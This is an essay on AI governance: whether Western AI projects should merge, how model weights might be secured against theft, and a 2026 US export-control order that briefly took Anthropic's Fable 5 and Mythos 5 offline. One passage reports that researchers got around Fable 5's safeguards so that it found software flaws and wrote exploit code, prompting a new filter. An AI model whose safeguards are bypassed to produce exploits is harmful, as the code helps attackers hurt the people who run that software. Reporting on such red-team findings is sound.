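A government worried about theft might decide to put its country's best AI researchers and chips into one project. It would have fewer systems to defend, and it could use its own intelligence staff and guarded sites. The project could also accept the slower work that the highest security levels require, since no domestic competitor could overtake it.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving at least a short monopoly on artificial general intelligence to a group of mostly English-speaking countries and countries essential to making chips. One reason is that a monopoly would make the weights easier to secure. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among its nine founding members, possibly using secret sharing, which splits a secret so that nobody can recover it without enough of the parts. The United States would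 have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions by itself. Releasing a model or its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Under this arrangement, the United States couldn't decrypt the stored weights alone, so security would restrain a lawful holder as well as thieves. But the weights have to be reassembled to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, where a president willing to break the treaty might seize a working copy. The proposal is tentative, and its author still worries that such a project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

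### Harder to steal from, but more worth stealing from

Hadshar and Davidson considered whether the Western projects should merge, and could not tell whether a merger would make theft more or less likely. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But thieves would have more reason to attack it, and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also be easier to get into than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings to protect.

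Suppose a foreign state tries once to steal model weights from each of three companies, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that it gets at least one model is about 66%. If the companies merge and better security halves the chance to 15% per attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 39%. But if the state tries seven times because the merged project is so valuable, the chance rises to about 68%, slightly higher than before the merger.

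Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether merging Western companies into a single project would reduce racing. The companies would no longer compete with one another, but teams inside the project might, and governments could limit the damage from competition without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since companies that want to look responsible may publish safety research and examine one another's systems. Combining the companies' chips might increase the American lead over China, but bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might merge its own companies in response. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

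They are much more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival Western project would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, so the merged project could more easily hide secret loyalties. It would also have no competitive reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI. It would work more closely with the government than several companies could, partly because there is only one president to deal with.

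Some of this power could be shared again. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But a government could change the project's rules, whereas competing companies have to sell good models to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

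Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because of the risk of concentrated power. They hold this view very tentatively, and say that the difference between a well-run and a badly run version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects. They might change their minds if several companies turned out to be impossible to secure, or if they thought AI was more likely to escape human control. (They put the risk of a catastrophe from that at less than 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do.)

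They also reject the argument that a merger is inevitable and governments might as well plan a good one. Rising training costs will favour fewer projects, but there is room for at least two if selling advanced AI brings in more than twice what it costs to build. A government that wants to be involved can hire companies or form partnerships with them, as it does with defence contractors.

If one company still threatened to leave the others behind, the government could make it sell them the weights of its older models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as the company's best one. Effective computing power takes into account better methods as well as more chips. Competitors would then get some of the help that a leak might have given them, and the government could decide which competitors were safe enough to receive the weights.

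### Protecting several companies at once

Hadshar and Davidson would prefer the government to provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it. The government would want this to keep the weights from China, and the companies would accept the expense because advanced AI is so profitable. Research might also make good security cheaper. They admit they aren't security experts, but see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect more than one project.

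Like Karnofsky, critics argue that when several companies have similar models, those models are only as secure as the least secure company. Each additional company also employs more people who might leak information or be spies.

A compulsory standard would partly answer this objection by improving security at the weakest company. But even if every company met the standard, a thief would have more chances with several targets than with one. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of theft, the chance of at least one model being stolen would be about 27%. For a merged project with equally good security, the chance would be 10% if the thief tried only once.

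It is reasonable to accept that extra risk if the merger would increase the risk of a seizure of power by more. A country has a stronger case for merging when the most likely thief is an especially dangerous dictatorship, but only if the merged project would be harder to steal from.

State-provided security could also make the companies less independent. A company that relies on the government to vet its staff and guard its data centres would find it hard to refuse government orders. The forum essay *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the United States will gain control of its AI companies in this way, one power at a time, and considers a merged national project unlikely.

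Some people favor public control for reasons other than security. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially, to preserve their work for the public. But a national laboratory would still need protection from the president who appointed its managers.

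### The June 2026 order on Fable 5

The US government has already shown how much it can control a model whose weights a private company holds. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, responded by switching off both models for everyone.

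Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) was based partly on a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get access to the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security.

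The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

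The order was mainly about access to the model, not the weight file, which nobody had stolen. It treated letting a foreigner use a model on Anthropic's computers as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was new. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the provider handed over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department didn't yet have it.

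The order also fitted poorly with an executive order that the president had signed ten days earlier, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The executive order called for a voluntary system in which companies could let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. It said that nothing in the section on this system authorised compulsory licences for releasing new models. Lutnick used a different law, so he didn't necessarily break the president's rule, but Anthropic still needed a licence.

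More than 100 approved organisations, including federal agencies, regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The public still couldn't use Fable 5. For a few days, then, the government had approved itself and selected companies to use a model that it was keeping from everyone else. This exclusive access was mild and brief, and it did not require the government to own the company or the weights.

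Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order, describes the terms. Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. His letter did not define those circumstances or give Anthropic a right to a hearing.

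Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and to assign staff to work with the testers. These precautions are sensible, and the company said it wanted the law to apply them equally to all developers, but it made the promises while the government was deciding whether Anthropic's best-known product could go back on sale.

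### Control without a merger

Other companies could learn from what happened to Anthropic. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also told the committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

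Congress had little part in the decision. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence was behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access.

A government that can switch a model off can't necessarily use it as it likes. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and an official plotting a coup would need the model's help as well as the power to deny it to others. The company had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after threatening to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, according to jhallard,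 in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

That dispute shows both the value and the limits of having several AI companies. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it without AI. But the refusal made the disagreement public and brought it before judges. If the government had owned the only project, nobody outside the government could have refused.

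Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, along with an order that defence contractors stop doing business with the company. In September an appeals court upheld the other, which allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

Control of this kind may also encourage other countries to race. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a stronger security case for American controls gives China more reason to see American AI companies as part of a national security project. China could draw that conclusion without a formal merger, so keeping the companies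 separate may do more to limit power at home than to ease the race.

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. The customer who challenged it dropped the case after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order lasted 18 days, about as long as Anthropic waited in March for a judge to temporarily block the Pentagon's first designation. In Davidson's fast scenario, where AI progress is nine times faster, AI would advance as much in 18 days as it ordinarily would in more than five months, so even a quick ruling might come too late.
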